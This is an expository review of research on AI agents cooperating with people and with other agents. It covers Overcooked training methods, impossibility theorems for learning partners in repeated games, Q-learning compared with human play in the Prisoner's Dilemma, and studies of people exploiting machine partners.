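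That method has two stages. In the first, several agents each learn by self-play across many generated environments. For Overcooked, the researchers used six of these agents as training partners, in early, middle and late versions, and held back two more for testing. In the second stage they freeze the partners and train a new agent, the cooperator, drawing both a partner and a kitchen for it to practise with. The cooperator's policy, π<sub>c</sub>, maximises

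$$J(\pi_c) = \mathbb{E}_{m \sim \mathcal{M},\; \pi_p \sim \mathcal{P}}\bigl[\,S(\pi_c, \pi_p; m)\,\bigr]$$

*S* is the joint score when the cooperator plays with partner π<sub>p</sub> in kitchen *m*, and 𝔼 is the average over kitchens drawn from the set *M* and partners drawn from the pool *P*. The earlier methods are special cases. Fictitious Co-Play keeps the kitchen fixed, and cross-environment training uses a copy of the cooperator as the partner.

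According to Zhang and colleagues, Jha and colleagues had already tried to combine the two kinds of variety, without good results. With the partner and the kitchen both changing, it is hard for an agent to work out which of them accounts for what it sees. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave the cooperator a second task, which is to predict the next state of the game. Its neural network condenses the game so far into a list of numbers, *z*. One part of the network uses *z* to choose an action, and another uses *z* and that action, *a*, to predict the next state, *s′*. The full objective subtracts a penalty for poor predictions:

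$$J(\pi_c) - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log p(s' \mid z, a)\bigr]$$

Here *p* is the probability the network assigned to what actually happened, and λ sets the weight of the prediction penalty. Before weighting, the penalty is 0.69 when *p* is 0.5 and 0.11 when *p* is 0.9.

The next state also depends on the partner's move. To predict whether an onion will be in the pot, the network has to predict whether the partner will drop one in, so *z* has to carry information about the partner. When the researchers removed the prediction task, scores with new partners clearly fell. They could also estimate from *z* how far along in training a simulated partner was. When they applied the same estimate to people, it loosely matched how much experience of Overcooked those people reported.

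In the five standard kitchens, the cooperator had the highest average score with separately trained partners, even though most of its rivals had trained in those kitchens and it had not. It also did best with models that imitate human players. In 100 other kitchens that were also new to it, it beat cross-environment training, while the methods that train in a single kitchen failed.

The study with people had 73 participants, aged 19 to 72. Each played in one of two kitchens, Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit, and played one 200-step game with each of six agents. Teams with the cooperator scored significantly higher than teams with any of the other five. Participants also rated the cooperator more adaptable and less frustrating, and said it got in their way less.

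It is tempting to credit a more varied set of partners, but the researchers' own measurements point elsewhere. They compared how differently the agents in each method's partner population act in the same situation, with 0 meaning that all of them act alike:

| Partner population | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit | Average of five kitchens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-Environment Co-Play | 0.245 | 0.334 | 0.299 |
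| Fictitious Co-Play | 0.384 | 0.377 | 0.309 |
| Maximum Entropy Population | 0.409 | 0.366 | 0.336 |
| CoMeDi | 0.456 | 0.493 | 0.429 |

Maximum Entropy Population is another method that rewards partners for behaving differently. In both kitchens where people played, the winning agent's partner population was the least varied of the four. This measure of variety is crude because it counts pointless differences as much as important ones. Still, the result suggests that the variety of kitchens and the prediction task accounted for much of the agent's success, and that adding more partners in one kitchen is less promising.

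Studies disagree about how the older methods rank. Jha and colleagues found that cross-environment training beat Fictitious Co-Play in cross-play on the standard kitchens. Kang and colleagues reran both and found Fictitious Co-Play ahead in three of four kitchens, by 107 to 52 in Counter Circuit. Each team compared its own method with its own reruns of the others, and neither of the 2026 studies tested the other's new method.

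### Nobody can cheat in these games

All of these are common-interest tasks, so an agent that follows its partner's lead can't be exploited.

The same training could fail badly in a mixed-motive game such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose an untrained partner, the kind that proved so useful in Fictitious Co-Play, cooperates at random half the time. With the 0-1-3-5 payoffs, cooperating with it earns an average of 1.5 a round and defecting earns 3. The fully trained partners may be no better, since self-play in this game can easily end in mutual defection. An agent trained to do well against this pool would learn to defect. To learn cooperation, it would need partners that retaliate and forgive. Random seeds can't be relied on to produce them, so designers would probably have to supply them, as Crandall and colleagues supplied the experts in S#.

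### A high joint score may not mean cooperation

Even when teammates share a goal, a team can score well because one member does nearly everything. McDonald and Gonzalez (2026) saw this in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* while demonstrating software for online experiments. In their version of Overcooked, 23 people played 20 games with an agent trained by self-play, and 18 pairs of people played 20 games together.

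The pairs of people improved steadily. Teams of a person and the agent showed no significant change, but over time the people in them made a larger share of the deliveries, while the total stayed about the same. McDonald and Gonzalez explain that the agent could do most of the task alone, which would hide whatever the people were learning. The extra deliveries people made apparently just replaced ones the agent would otherwise have made.

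The groups were small and played in only one kitchen, and McDonald and Gonzalez present the study as a proof of concept. Their agent was also trained by plain self-play, so agents trained with varied partners may not do most of their team's work as this one did. But the study shows that a joint score isn't enough to rule out that they do.

One remedy is to test in a kitchen where neither cook can finish a soup alone. In Forced Coordination, one player can only pass ingredients and dishes across a counter, and the other can only cook and deliver. Strouse et al. and Kang et al. used this layout in their studies with people. Jha et al. and Zhang et al. used only Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, and in Counter Circuit one cook can make and deliver soup alone by walking all the way round. It would also help to report what each player scores alone, as Sarkar et al. did for people.

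Researchers have used several other measures alongside the score:

| Study | People | Measures besides joint score |
|---|---|---|
| Strouse and colleagues | 114 | Choice between the last two partners, time spent moving, use of each pot |
| Jha and colleagues | 80 | Seven ratings, collisions |
| Zhang and colleagues | 73 | Seven ratings, including adaptability, frustration and getting in the way |
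| Kang and colleagues | 40 | Collisions per delivery, one rating of teamwork |
| McDonald and Gonzalez | 59 | Who made each delivery |

These measures can disagree with the score, as they did for E3T. They can also favor an agent that contributes little. An agent that stands aside whenever a person approaches will have few collisions and may be pleasant to play with. Counting collisions per delivery partly corrects for this, because an idle agent also lowers the number of deliveries. Recording who did which part of the work is more direct, but few of these studies did it.

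### Testing variety against human data

The study by Strouse and colleagues is still the clearest comparison of the two approaches, and one of its results favours human data. People delivered about as many soups with the agent trained on human play as with the one from the population of 32, yet they significantly preferred the first (p = 0.003). They liked something about human-like play that the score didn't measure. The study by Zhang and colleagues can't settle which approach is better, because none of its six agents had learned from human play.

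A fairer test would keep the training method the same and change only where the partners come from. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, designed experiments along these lines. They fit a model to recorded games, use it to generate new partners with different styles, and train an agent with those partners. The recordings can come from simulated agents or people. Because human recordings are scarce, the model can also learn from simulated games first and then be adjusted with human ones. Their user study tested nine agents with the same participants.

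The choice of task also matters. Overcooked favors training with varied partners because there are only so many sensible ways to share a small kitchen, and a few dozen partners can cover most of them. Strouse and colleagues warn that a more complex game might need an unrealistically large pool, and that their method may produce poor partners when the reward doesn't match how people approach the task. Hanabi, where players use written conventions, would be a much harder test, as would a version of Overcooked in which some people want tomato soup. If an agent that had never seen human play did as well on such tests as one trained on thousands of human games, the case for human data would be much weaker.

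## What a learner cannot do with few rounds and little computation

An agent that has practised with enough partners and kitchens can work with many strangers, but sceptics doubt that any learner could work with all of them. An agent may have too few rounds to learn from, or too little memory and computing power to use what it has learned. It may also start with a wrong or incomplete model of how its partner behaves, which more rounds and a faster computer won't necessarily correct.

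### Two partners who act alike until the test

In one example, an agent plays a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 0, 1, 3 and 5 for 50 rounds, but the players don't know the number of rounds in advance. The agent's partner either always cooperates or is the unforgiving partner described earlier, who stops cooperating for good after one defection. The agent can play safe by always cooperating, or it can defect once to see how the partner reacts and from then on play the best reply to that partner.

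| Agent's plan | Earns from an unconditional cooperator | Earns from an unforgiving partner |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate in every round | 150 | 150 |
| Test in round 1, then best reply | 250 | 54 |
| Test in round 25, then best reply | 202 | 102 |

If the agent tests its partner by defecting in round 1, it can keep defecting against the unconditional cooperator and earn 5 in each of the 50 rounds. With the unforgiving partner, it earns 5 once and then 1 in each of the other 49 rounds. An agent that tests in round *t* earns a total of 252 − 2*t* with the unconditional cooperator and 52 + 2*t* with the unforgiving partner.

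No plan can earn 250 from one partner and 150 from the other, because the two make the same moves until the agent defects. An agent that waits until round 25 to defect has learned nothing by then, and with either partner it finishes 48 points short of the best total in the table.

The right choice therefore depends on what the agent believed before the game. If *q* is the probability that the partner is an unconditional cooperator, testing in round 1 does better than steady cooperation on average when

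$$250q + 54(1-q) > 150, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad q > \frac{96}{196} \approx 0.49$$

In a much longer game the threshold rises slightly, towards 0.5, but the agent still can't learn *q* by cooperating. More computing power wouldn't help, because the problem is simple enough to solve by hand. The agent lacks information about its partner, which it could get only by defecting, and that may end the cooperation.

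Defecting as a test is dangerous because the partner does not forgive. With tit-for-tat, an agent that defects once and then cooperates earns 5, then 0, then 3 in each of the remaining 48 rounds. Its total is 149, one point less than if it had always cooperated.

A designer who cares more about cooperation than profit can also easily avoid the problem in this example by having the agent play safe. The agent then gives up only the chance to exploit someone who never retaliates. This solution doesn't work in common-interest tasks, because the agent's best reply to a partner is also what's best for the partner.

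### Forgiving partners can still defeat a learner

Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies in Repeated Games*, study a learner trying to cooperate with an unknown partner that also adapts. In their first example, the learner gets 2 if both players choose the first action or both choose the second. The partner also has a safe action that gives the learner 1 whatever the learner does. One possible partner insists on the first action and another insists on the second, and each switches permanently to the safe action if the learner ever does anything else. The learner doesn't know which partner it has, so no strategy can guarantee it 2. The best it can do is toss a coin at the start, which gives it an average of 1.5 with each partner.

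It is hardly surprising that grudges cause trouble, so Loftin and Oliehoek next rule them out. They require the partner to be "open-ended" with respect to a set of fixed strategies for the learner. If the learner commits to one of these strategies, *e*, from any point on, its long-run average payoff must be the same whatever happened before:

$$V(e, \phi \mid h) = \mu_e \quad \text{for every history } h$$

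Here φ is the partner's strategy. With such a partner, no early mistake does permanent harm.

The measure of the learner's performance is its adaptive regret, the difference between the long-run average payoff of the best fixed strategy, played from the beginning, and what the learner actually gets. Unlike the kind of regret that makes constant defection look good against tit-for-tat, adaptive regret accounts for how the partner would have behaved if the learner had acted differently.

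Their main theorem concerns infinitely repeated games with payoffs between 0 and 1, in which the learner knows the payoffs. For any *N* of at least 3, there is a game with *N* actions for each player, and a finite set of fixed strategies, such that *every* learning algorithm has some open-ended partner with whom its regret is at least

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{N-2}{N}-\delta\right]^2$$

δ is a number between 0 and (*N* − 2)/*N* that the person constructing the partner can make as small as they like. If δ is close to 0, the guaranteed regret is about 0.06 with three actions and 0.32 with ten, and it approaches 0.5 as the number of actions grows.

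The game in the proof is simple. Both players pick one of the *N* actions, and the learner gets 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. Loftin and Oliehoek then build a different partner depending on whether the learner eventually settles down:

- **The learner settles on one action.** The partner chooses at random until the learner has almost certainly settled. From then on, it matches one special action whenever the learner chose that action in the previous round, and otherwise keeps choosing at random. The special action is the one the learner was least likely to settle on. With ten actions, the learner usually ends up earning 0.1 a round when it could have earned 1.
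- **The learner never stops switching.** The partner works out how long the learner will probably stay with its current action, chooses at random for that long, and only then starts to match. The learner keeps leaving too early. It could have earned 1 a round by staying with any action for long enough.

Chance determines whether some algorithms settle or keep exploring in a given game. For these algorithms, the theorem's weaker bound comes from whichever of the two partners does more damage.

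The learner in this result fails even with infinitely many rounds and unlimited computing power, because it doesn't know enough about its partner. In that sense, the sceptical case is stronger than one based on short games or slow computers.

The result is also weaker because Loftin and Oliehoek design the partner for a given algorithm, with complete knowledge of how it works. They don't claim that a single partner defeats every algorithm. Few people know an agent's code, and a person who wants the shared reward has no reason to withhold it until just after the agent gives up. For an algorithm that may or may not settle, the required partner may not even be computable. It is still unknown whether some computable algorithm can do well with every computable open-ended partner.

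A more ordinary partner can cause similar trouble in a short game. Fictitious play is a classic learning rule that plays the best reply to the average of the other player's past moves. In the game with the safe action, suppose the learner has chosen the first action 30 times. A partner using fictitious play won't move to the second action until the learner has chosen that one 31 times, and a 50-round game ends before that. The partner would switch in a longer game, but to the learner it looks like one that never will. Several older algorithms guarantee good results only if some fixed number of rounds is always enough to evaluate a strategy, and Loftin and Oliehoek prove that fictitious play violates this assumption.

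### Predicting someone who is predicting you

A learner might try to avoid these problems by starting with a wide range of hypotheses about its partner and updating their probabilities as it plays. Economists hoped that two players who did this would end up in a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own. In a 1997 paper, John Nachbar found an obstacle to reaching an equilibrium this way.

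*Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1997) considers two players in an infinitely repeated game who discount future payoffs. Each starts with beliefs about the other's strategy and plays the best reply to those beliefs. According to an earlier result by Kalai and Lehrer, their play would come to resemble a Nash equilibrium if they learned to predict each other. But in many such games, if their beliefs satisfy a diversity condition that Nachbar calls neutrality, each player will choose a strategy that the other was certain would not be played.

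The two partners from the 50-round example show roughly how this can happen. Suppose two players each believe that the other is an unconditional cooperator with probability 0.6 and unforgiving with probability 0.4. Testing the other player by defecting in round 1 earns 171.6 on average, compared with 150 for steady cooperation, so both defect, even though each was certain that the other would cooperate in that round. The best reply to their beliefs was a third strategy, "defect once, then adapt", which those beliefs left out. If they add it, the best reply changes again and may again be a strategy they left out. Nachbar's theorem covers much richer beliefs, but these players face the same circularity, because what one should expect depends on what the other expects.

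Nachbar (2003) proved a more general version in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*. He showed that for a large class of repeated games, no beliefs can satisfy all of the conditions he calls learnability, consistency and CS, a diversity condition.

Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, replies that this requirement is too strong, because players only need to be able to learn the strategies that would be optimal to play, not every strategy in some set. Under this weaker requirement, players can learn to play an equilibrium in many of the games that Nachbar's result covers, including coordination games. That is encouraging for tasks like the corridor, where people mainly need to settle on a side. It is less reassuring for the Prisoner's Dilemma, where constant mutual defection is also a Nash equilibrium, so players can learn to predict it perfectly without learning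 to cooperate.

### Limits can remove an equilibrium or create one

These results concern players who can calculate a best reply, however complicated it is, but real agents often can't. In *Existence of Multiagent Equilibria with Limited Agents*, Bowling and Veloso (2004) define a limitation as anything that can keep an agent from learning or playing an optimal policy. Their examples include a robot that always stops when an obstacle is too close, and designers' shortcuts to make learning manageable. They ask whether a Nash equilibrium still exists when the players can use only some of their strategies.

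Q-learning assigns one action to each situation, so it can't learn to randomise. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each move at random a third of the time. If neither can randomise, whoever is losing or drawing can always do better by switching, so play never settles. Bowling and Veloso point out that learners of this kind can settle with each other only at an equilibrium. They therefore can't settle if their limitations leave no equilibrium.

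Bowling and Veloso also give sufficient conditions under which equilibria still exist, and identify three general classes of games and limitations that meet these conditions. In their experiments, learning with limitations worked when the conditions held.

Being unable to randomise hurts cooperation less than it hurts play in rock-paper-scissors. Neither always defecting nor permanently punishing a defection requires randomness, so the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma still has both an uncooperative equilibrium and a cooperative one. In a common-interest task with a finite number of policies to choose from, the pair of policies with the highest shared reward is always an equilibrium, because no switch by either player can raise the reward they share. The players still have to find that pair, and its reward may be much lower than less limited players could achieve.

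In some games, limits help players cooperate. If both players know that a Prisoner's Dilemma will end at round 50, reasoning backwards from that round leads them to defect throughout. Abraham Neyman showed in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985) that cooperation can still be an equilibrium if the complexity of the players' strategies is limited. This is true even when the players care only about their own payoffs and know everything about the game.

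A standard way to measure a strategy's complexity is to treat it as a simple machine, or automaton, and count its internal states. Each state specifies a move, and the partner's move determines which state comes next. The unforgiving strategy needs only two states, one for cooperating and one for defecting. Exploiting it in the last round, by cooperating for 49 rounds and then defecting, takes 50 states. The machine has to count the rounds, and because its partner makes the same move every time, it can count only by moving to a new state each round.

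Suppose, then, that neither player can use more than 49 states. A machine that ever defects against a steady cooperator must do so by round 49. Against the unforgiving strategy, first defecting in round *t* earns at most 52 + 2*t*, which is 150 in round 49, no more than steady cooperation earns. Only waiting until round 50 to defect would earn more, and the machine can't count that far. Two unforgiving machines are therefore in equilibrium, and they cooperate throughout.

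Players may still be able to cooperate even when their limits are very large and they can count to the last round. Neyman's later paper *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* lets the limits grow with the length of the game, *n*. Both limits are at least *n*, and at least one grows more slowly than exponentially. As *n* increases, the possible equilibrium payoffs approach every achievable pair that gives each player at least its guaranteed minimum. In the game with payoffs of 0, 1, 3 and 5, these include the payoffs from mutual cooperation and from mutual defection.

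A cap on complexity therefore allows cooperation but does not make it likely. Neyman's players also start with suitable strategies, whereas a learner has to find them.

### How Q-learners compare with people

*Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compared Q-learning with people in twelve versions of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player earned 32, 40 or 48 for mutual cooperation, depending on the version, and always 25 for mutual defection. When only one player defected, the defector earned 50 and the cooperator 12. The versions also differed in the weight on future payoffs, which ranged from 0.5 to 0.95. In the laboratory, this weight was the chance of another round.

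The researchers paired people with other people and programs with other programs. They ran new experiments with 240 participants at two German universities and took data for the other versions of the game from earlier studies. In the main simulations, two Q-learning programs with a memory of one round trained together until neither had changed its policy for 100 million rounds, or until they had played a billion rounds in total. The researchers then counted how often each program cooperated over 1,000 more rounds, and repeated this process 1,000 times for each version of the game.

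People cooperated more in all twelve versions, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. These are four of them:

| Reward for mutual cooperation | Chance of another round | People cooperated | Q-learners cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.5 | 8% | 0% |
| 40 | 0.75 | 60% | under 1% |
| 40 | 0.9 | 80% | 39% |
| 48 | 0.9 | 89% | 66% |

The differences in the last two rows were large but not statistically significant. Each row had only six independent groups of people, and results varied a lot from one pair of programs to the next.

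The comparison favours the programs in one important respect, because their figures come from after training, while the human figures include the rounds in which people were still learning. The researchers say people needed only a small number of rounds, or a few games, to start cooperating, but they describe the Q-learners' training as lasting hundreds of thousands of rounds. The figure of 100 million reflects a deliberately strict stopping rule, not the number of rounds a Q-learner needs. The researchers also note that people don't start from scratch, since they have been learning to cooperate all their lives.

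Giving the programs more practice or memory did not reliably raise their cooperation to human levels. When Kasberger and colleagues had the programs explore far more, the programs cooperated about 2 to 4 percentage points more than people in the two versions most favourable to cooperation. But with a reward of 40 and a 0.9 chance of another round, their cooperation fell from 39% to about 20%. Extending their memory from one round to three increased the number of situations they had to learn about from 4 to 64. With the original amount of exploration and the most favourable payoffs, this longer memory reduced cooperation from 60% to 46%.

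Cooperation was even lower in a more realistic training setup, where the researchers regularly reshuffled partners within groups of ten programs, as they did with people. It stayed below 10% in all but the two most favourable versions. A Q-learner that cooperates with one long-term partner may therefore have learned something that works only with that partner.

One of the programs' most common strategies fits this description. It cooperates only if both players defected in the previous round. Two programs that use it alternate forever between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so they cooperate half the time. The strategy isn't an equilibrium, a partner can easily exploit it, and people in these experiments didn't use it. It disappeared when the researchers reshuffled partners in groups of ten.

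Kasberger and colleagues tested only basic Q-learning, which keeps its estimates in a table, and they leave open whether other designs would do better. They also never paired a program with a person.

In *Understanding Human-AI Cooperation Through Game-Theory and Reinforcement Learning Models*, Schelble, Flathmann and colleagues (2021) recruited 226 people online to play either the Prisoner's Dilemma or Hawk Dove, a game much like Chicken. Each person played three games of ten turns with one of three learning agents. One agent used a deep Q-network, which replaces the table in Q-learning with a neural network. The other two used vanilla policy gradient and proximal policy optimisation, methods that adjust the policy directly.

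Pairs with the deep Q-network scored significantly higher for cooperation, by about 0.47 points on a scale from 1 to 4. The choice of learning method therefore seems to matter even in games this short. But the advantage varied with the game, and the scale is hard to interpret. A turn scored 1 if both players defected, 2 if only the program cooperated, 3 if only the person did, and 4 if both did. A program that exploited a trusting person would therefore score higher than one that let the person exploit it. The study also had no pairs of people for comparison, and the researchers found no significant difference between the agents in how much cooperation improved over the three games. So the study gives little evidence about how fast any of them adapted.

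### Starting with better assumptions

Loftin and Oliehoek themselves give the most direct reply to the impossibility results, which is that an agent doesn't have to suit every conceivable partner. They suggest assuming that the partner adapts only when it has a reason to.

In one version of this idea, the partner plays the simplest best reply to its beliefs about the learner. The partner who insists on the first action and never forgives anything else would drop that threat if it were sure that the learner would always choose the first action. The threat would add complexity without adding payoff, so the partner would just match that action every time. If it thinks the learner is equally likely to stick to either action, a strategy that adapts is worth the extra complexity. Another version, based on level-*k* thinking, limits how many steps ahead the partner reasons. This could rule out a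 partner who has studied the learner's every habit in order to frustrate it, while still allowing partners who learn.

Loftin and Oliehoek leave algorithms with guarantees under either assumption to future work. Both assumptions also require the agent to know something about what the partner expects, and people may not choose the simplest best reply, particularly when they feel cheated.

Evidence about people can supply some of the missing knowledge. Kasberger and colleagues found that people cooperated mainly by using tit-for-tat or the unforgiving strategy, known as grim trigger. In the four versions with a reward of at least 40 and a chance of another round of at least 0.9, these two families of strategies accounted for an estimated 83% to 95% of what people did. Unconditional cooperation was less common.

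In the 50-round example, a test in round 1 gains 100 points with an unconditional cooperator, but loses 1 with tit-for-tat and 96 with grim trigger. The test is worthwhile only if unconditional cooperators are at least about as common as unforgiving partners. If people in that game resemble the ones in these experiments, an agent should probably not run it. The agent can't work this out from the first few rounds, but it can start the game with this information.

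Built-in strategies, another form of prior knowledge, allow S# to negotiate within a few dozen rounds. But they can fail with an unforgiving partner, because S# may open by demanding a deal in which it defects every other round, and one such defection permanently ends that partner's cooperation.

### Adapting without retraining

An agent can also learn in advance how to adapt. Continuing to train a neural network with each new partner is too slow when the partner is a person. Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *CooT*, say that it often takes thousands or even millions of recorded games, and cite work by Nekoei and colleagues on the problem in Hanabi.

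Wang and colleagues instead use in-context learning. The network's internal settings stay fixed after training, but its input includes a record of recent games with the current partner, which lets it adapt. A language model can pick up a pattern from a few examples in a prompt in much the same way.

To train their agent, CooT, the researchers first created partners with hidden preferences in Overcooked, using the method of Yu and colleagues. For each partner they trained another agent to play the best reply. CooT then saw records of up to five games between a partner and its best-reply agent, together with a new situation, *s*, and had to predict what the best-reply agent would do there. Training minimised

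$$-\log p(\hat a \mid s, C)$$

*C* is the record of past games, *â* is the best-reply agent's action, and *p* is the probability CooT gave to that action. The new situation didn't follow on from the recorded games, so CooT couldn't just continue them and had to work out what sort of partner it had.

With a new partner, CooT starts with an empty record and adds each game as it finishes. The researchers tested it in five kitchens with 10 to 15 partners it had not played with before, for 50 games each. It averaged 68.8 points a game, compared with 56.2 for an agent trained by Yu and colleagues' method. Training that agent further with each new partner raised its score only to 56.3. CooT improved over roughly the first 15 games and then levelled off. When the researchers replaced its partner with one that had different preferences, CooT took one to six games to recover.

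CooT did best with a record of five games and got worse with longer records, which the researchers attributed to the older games being out of date. On average, it earned only 57% of what the best reply to each partner would have earned.

The researchers then asked 36 people to play in the ring-shaped kitchen. Each person played eight games in a row with each of four agents, in random order and without knowing which was which:

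| Agent | Average score | Rating for collaboration | Rating for adaptivity | People who chose it as best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooT | 63.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 18 |
| Maximum Entropy Population | 53.0 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 8 |
| Imitator trained on the best replies | 51.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 5 |
| Yu and colleagues' method | 40.5 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 5 |

Half the participants preferred CooT out of four agents, which is a clear result. The evidence that it adapted to them is weaker. Its lead in the adaptivity rating was small, and the reported margins for the two highest scores overlap. The average also doesn't show whether its play improved over the eight games. In written comments, people mentioned CooT's adaptation more often than any other agent's, but in only nine of 144 comments.

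These numbers also count whole games of Overcooked, each with many moves, so a handful of games gives CooT far more to observe than a handful of rounds in the Prisoner's Dilemma. And because both cooks share the reward, CooT can experiment without provoking retaliation. In-context learning would not solve the 50-round example by itself, because a partner who always cooperates and one who never forgives a defection behave identically until the agent defects. It could help only if training had taught the agent how common each type of partner is and how much reward it could lose by defecting to test one.

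Large language models might be able to do this, since they learn in context and are trained on a great deal of text about how people behave. In an earlier version of their paper, Kasberger and colleagues tested two language models in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and name OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, in a version from March 2023. The models' cooperation did not respond to the reward for cooperating or to the weight on the future, although that of people and Q-learners does. Models have improved so much since then that the result is weak evidence about current ones.

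## Whether people cooperate with a partner they know is a machine

People cooperate less with a partner they believe to be a machine, even if it plays just as a human partner would. Researchers call this the machine penalty. Because of it, an agent could model people well, practise with varied partners and adapt quickly, and still fail. Crandall and colleagues avoided the problem in most of their experiments by hiding whether players were people or machines. If the penalty is large and permanent, a better algorithm won't help much.

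### The same game under true and false labels

To separate the effect of the label from the effect of how a machine plays, researchers need some participants with a wrong belief about their partner. Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, recruited 698 people online to play at least 50 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma without messages. Half played with another person and half with S++. The researchers told about half of each group the truth and misled the rest:

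| Actual partner | What the researchers told participants | People | Participants' cooperation over 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 170 | Declined |
| Human | Bot | 180 | Lower, and also declined |
| S++ | Human | 160 | Highest, and held steady |
| S++ | Bot | 188 | Held steady at a lower level |

People cooperated in 46% of rounds with S++ and 41% with a human, averaged over whether they were told their partner was a bot or a human. But telling people that S++ was a bot lowered cooperation by about ten percentage points, which eliminated its advantage. People who knew that S++ was a bot cooperated less than people who knew that their partner was human. This gap closed only late in the game, because cooperation between people had declined by then.

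The difference in cooperation in the first round was small and not statistically significant. In the second and third rounds, people cooperated significantly less with a partner labelled a bot, whatever that partner had done so far. The researchers found no statistically significant evidence that the label's effect faded over the 50 rounds, although S++ rewarded cooperation throughout.

The people who imposed the penalty probably earned less as a result. People who cooperated more with S++ also tended to earn more (a correlation of 0.58), although some of that could reflect luck in how the game began. The researchers told another 190 people beforehand that they would probably do better if they treated the bot like a human, but these people behaved much like those who hadn't received the advice.

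S++ made the problem somewhat worse. Its aspiration level started at 3, the payoff for mutual cooperation, and fell as people defected. It fell further when people knew they were playing with a bot, and a lower aspiration level makes S++ less likely to try for mutual cooperation. A little reluctance from people could therefore make S++ less cooperative, which would give people less reason to cooperate. The ten-point difference includes the effect of this feedback, so it may overstate people's initial reluctance to cooperate with a machine.

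### Expecting cooperation but not returning it

People might cooperate less with machines because they expect machines to be selfish, or because they expect machines to cooperate and see a chance to take advantage. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) tried to distinguish these explanations in nine experiments. Each pair played a game only once, so nobody had to worry about retaliation. The researchers told participants that the AI was being developed to reason much as people do, and its choices did mimic human choices.

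The Trust game, in which only the second player can exploit the other, is the clearest test. The first player can end the game at once, which gives each player 30 points, or cooperate and let the second player decide. The second player can then share, which gives each player 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing.

These are the results for that game and three others, where both players chose at the same time:

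| Game | Expected a human to cooperate | Expected an AI to cooperate | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with an AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 56% | 55% | 74% | 78% |
| Trust, second player | 79% | 83% | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 59% | 52% | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 67% | 70% | 69% | 56% |
| Stag Hunt | 78% | 79% | 86% | 80% |

None of the differences in expectations was statistically significant, so distrust doesn't explain the results. First players trusted the AI as readily as they trusted a person. But second players, who knew that their partner had just cooperated, reciprocated more than twice as often with a person as with an AI.

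The researchers included the Stag Hunt to check whether people just wanted to beat the machine. In this game, each player gets 100 points if both cooperate, while a player who defects gets 50 whatever the other does. Someone who defects on a cooperative partner leaves that partner with 0, and so finishes ahead but earns 50 points less than by cooperating. Few people did this, and cooperation with the AI was not significantly lower than with humans. People seem to have exploited machines for the money rather than for the pleasure of winning.

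The evidence from the Trust game is strong. The differences in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken are less certain, because Karpus and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. That is defensible when the direction is predicted in advance, but with ordinary two-tailed tests both p-values would have been just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

### Guilt, and a country without the penalty

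Participants felt guilty about exploiting humans but not about exploiting the AI, which could explain much of why they cooperated less with the AI. In a game played once, only guilt deters the second player from taking 100 points instead of 70. On the road, disapproval can also be a deterrent, since a driver who pushes in may get an angry look from a human driver but not from a self-driving car.

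People may also believe that a machine can't be hurt, or that it gives up nothing by cooperating. Exploiting a machine does no obvious harm if no person loses as a result, but many machines will act on someone's behalf. A cyclist who cuts off an automated car delays its passengers, and a supplier who cheats a negotiating program takes money from the company that runs it.

If guilt matters, the penalty could vary with how people feel about machines. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) had 600 people in Japan play the Trust game and the Prisoner's Dilemma. They translated the earlier study's instructions and compared the results with those of the 604 Americans who had played the same two games.

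They predicted that people in Japan would also exploit the AI, though perhaps less, but participants there cooperated with the AI as much as with humans. These participants also felt much the same about exploiting either kind of partner. The Americans, who cooperated less with the AI than with humans, felt bad only about exploiting humans.

Two countries are too few to establish that guilt was the cause, and it is unclear why the countries differ. Karpus and colleagues cite a review of 50 studies which concluded that people in Japan see robots less positively than people in several Western countries do. This counts against the common suggestion that Japanese religious traditions might make people more considerate towards robots by allowing objects to have souls. The Japanese participants also played in mid-2021, before chatbots such as ChatGPT were widely available. Still, the result is good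 evidence that the machine penalty isn't universal.

### Fairness worked better than generosity

Giving machines human-like faces and emotional expressions has done little to reduce the penalty, according to Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) in *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*. They instead changed the machine's character, using agents based on large language models.

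Their experiment had 1,152 participants, who played a Prisoner's Dilemma with a new partner in each round. Before choosing, the two players exchanged two rounds of messages. Everyone knew whether their partners were people or machines. The researchers gave the agents one of three personas:

- The cooperative agents tried to help their human partner and practically always cooperated.
- The selfish agents cared only about their own payoff and usually defected.
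- The fair agents weighed their own interest against the common interest, with slightly more weight on their own. They usually cooperated.

People cooperated with the fair agents about as often as other participants cooperated with humans (p = 0.3 for the difference). They cooperated significantly less with the selfish and the cooperative agents. The cooperative agents were less successful than the fair ones because they were nicer, although participants rated both as more trustworthy and likable than humans.

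This fits the finding that people exploit machines they expect to be benevolent. When the researchers asked participants to guess how often others cooperated, those who met cooperative agents were split, apparently because some expected people to return the agents' cooperation and others expected people to take advantage of it. Participants who met fair agents gave the highest estimates, above even those who played with humans. Beliefs about what others do were also the best predictor of whether a participant cooperated.

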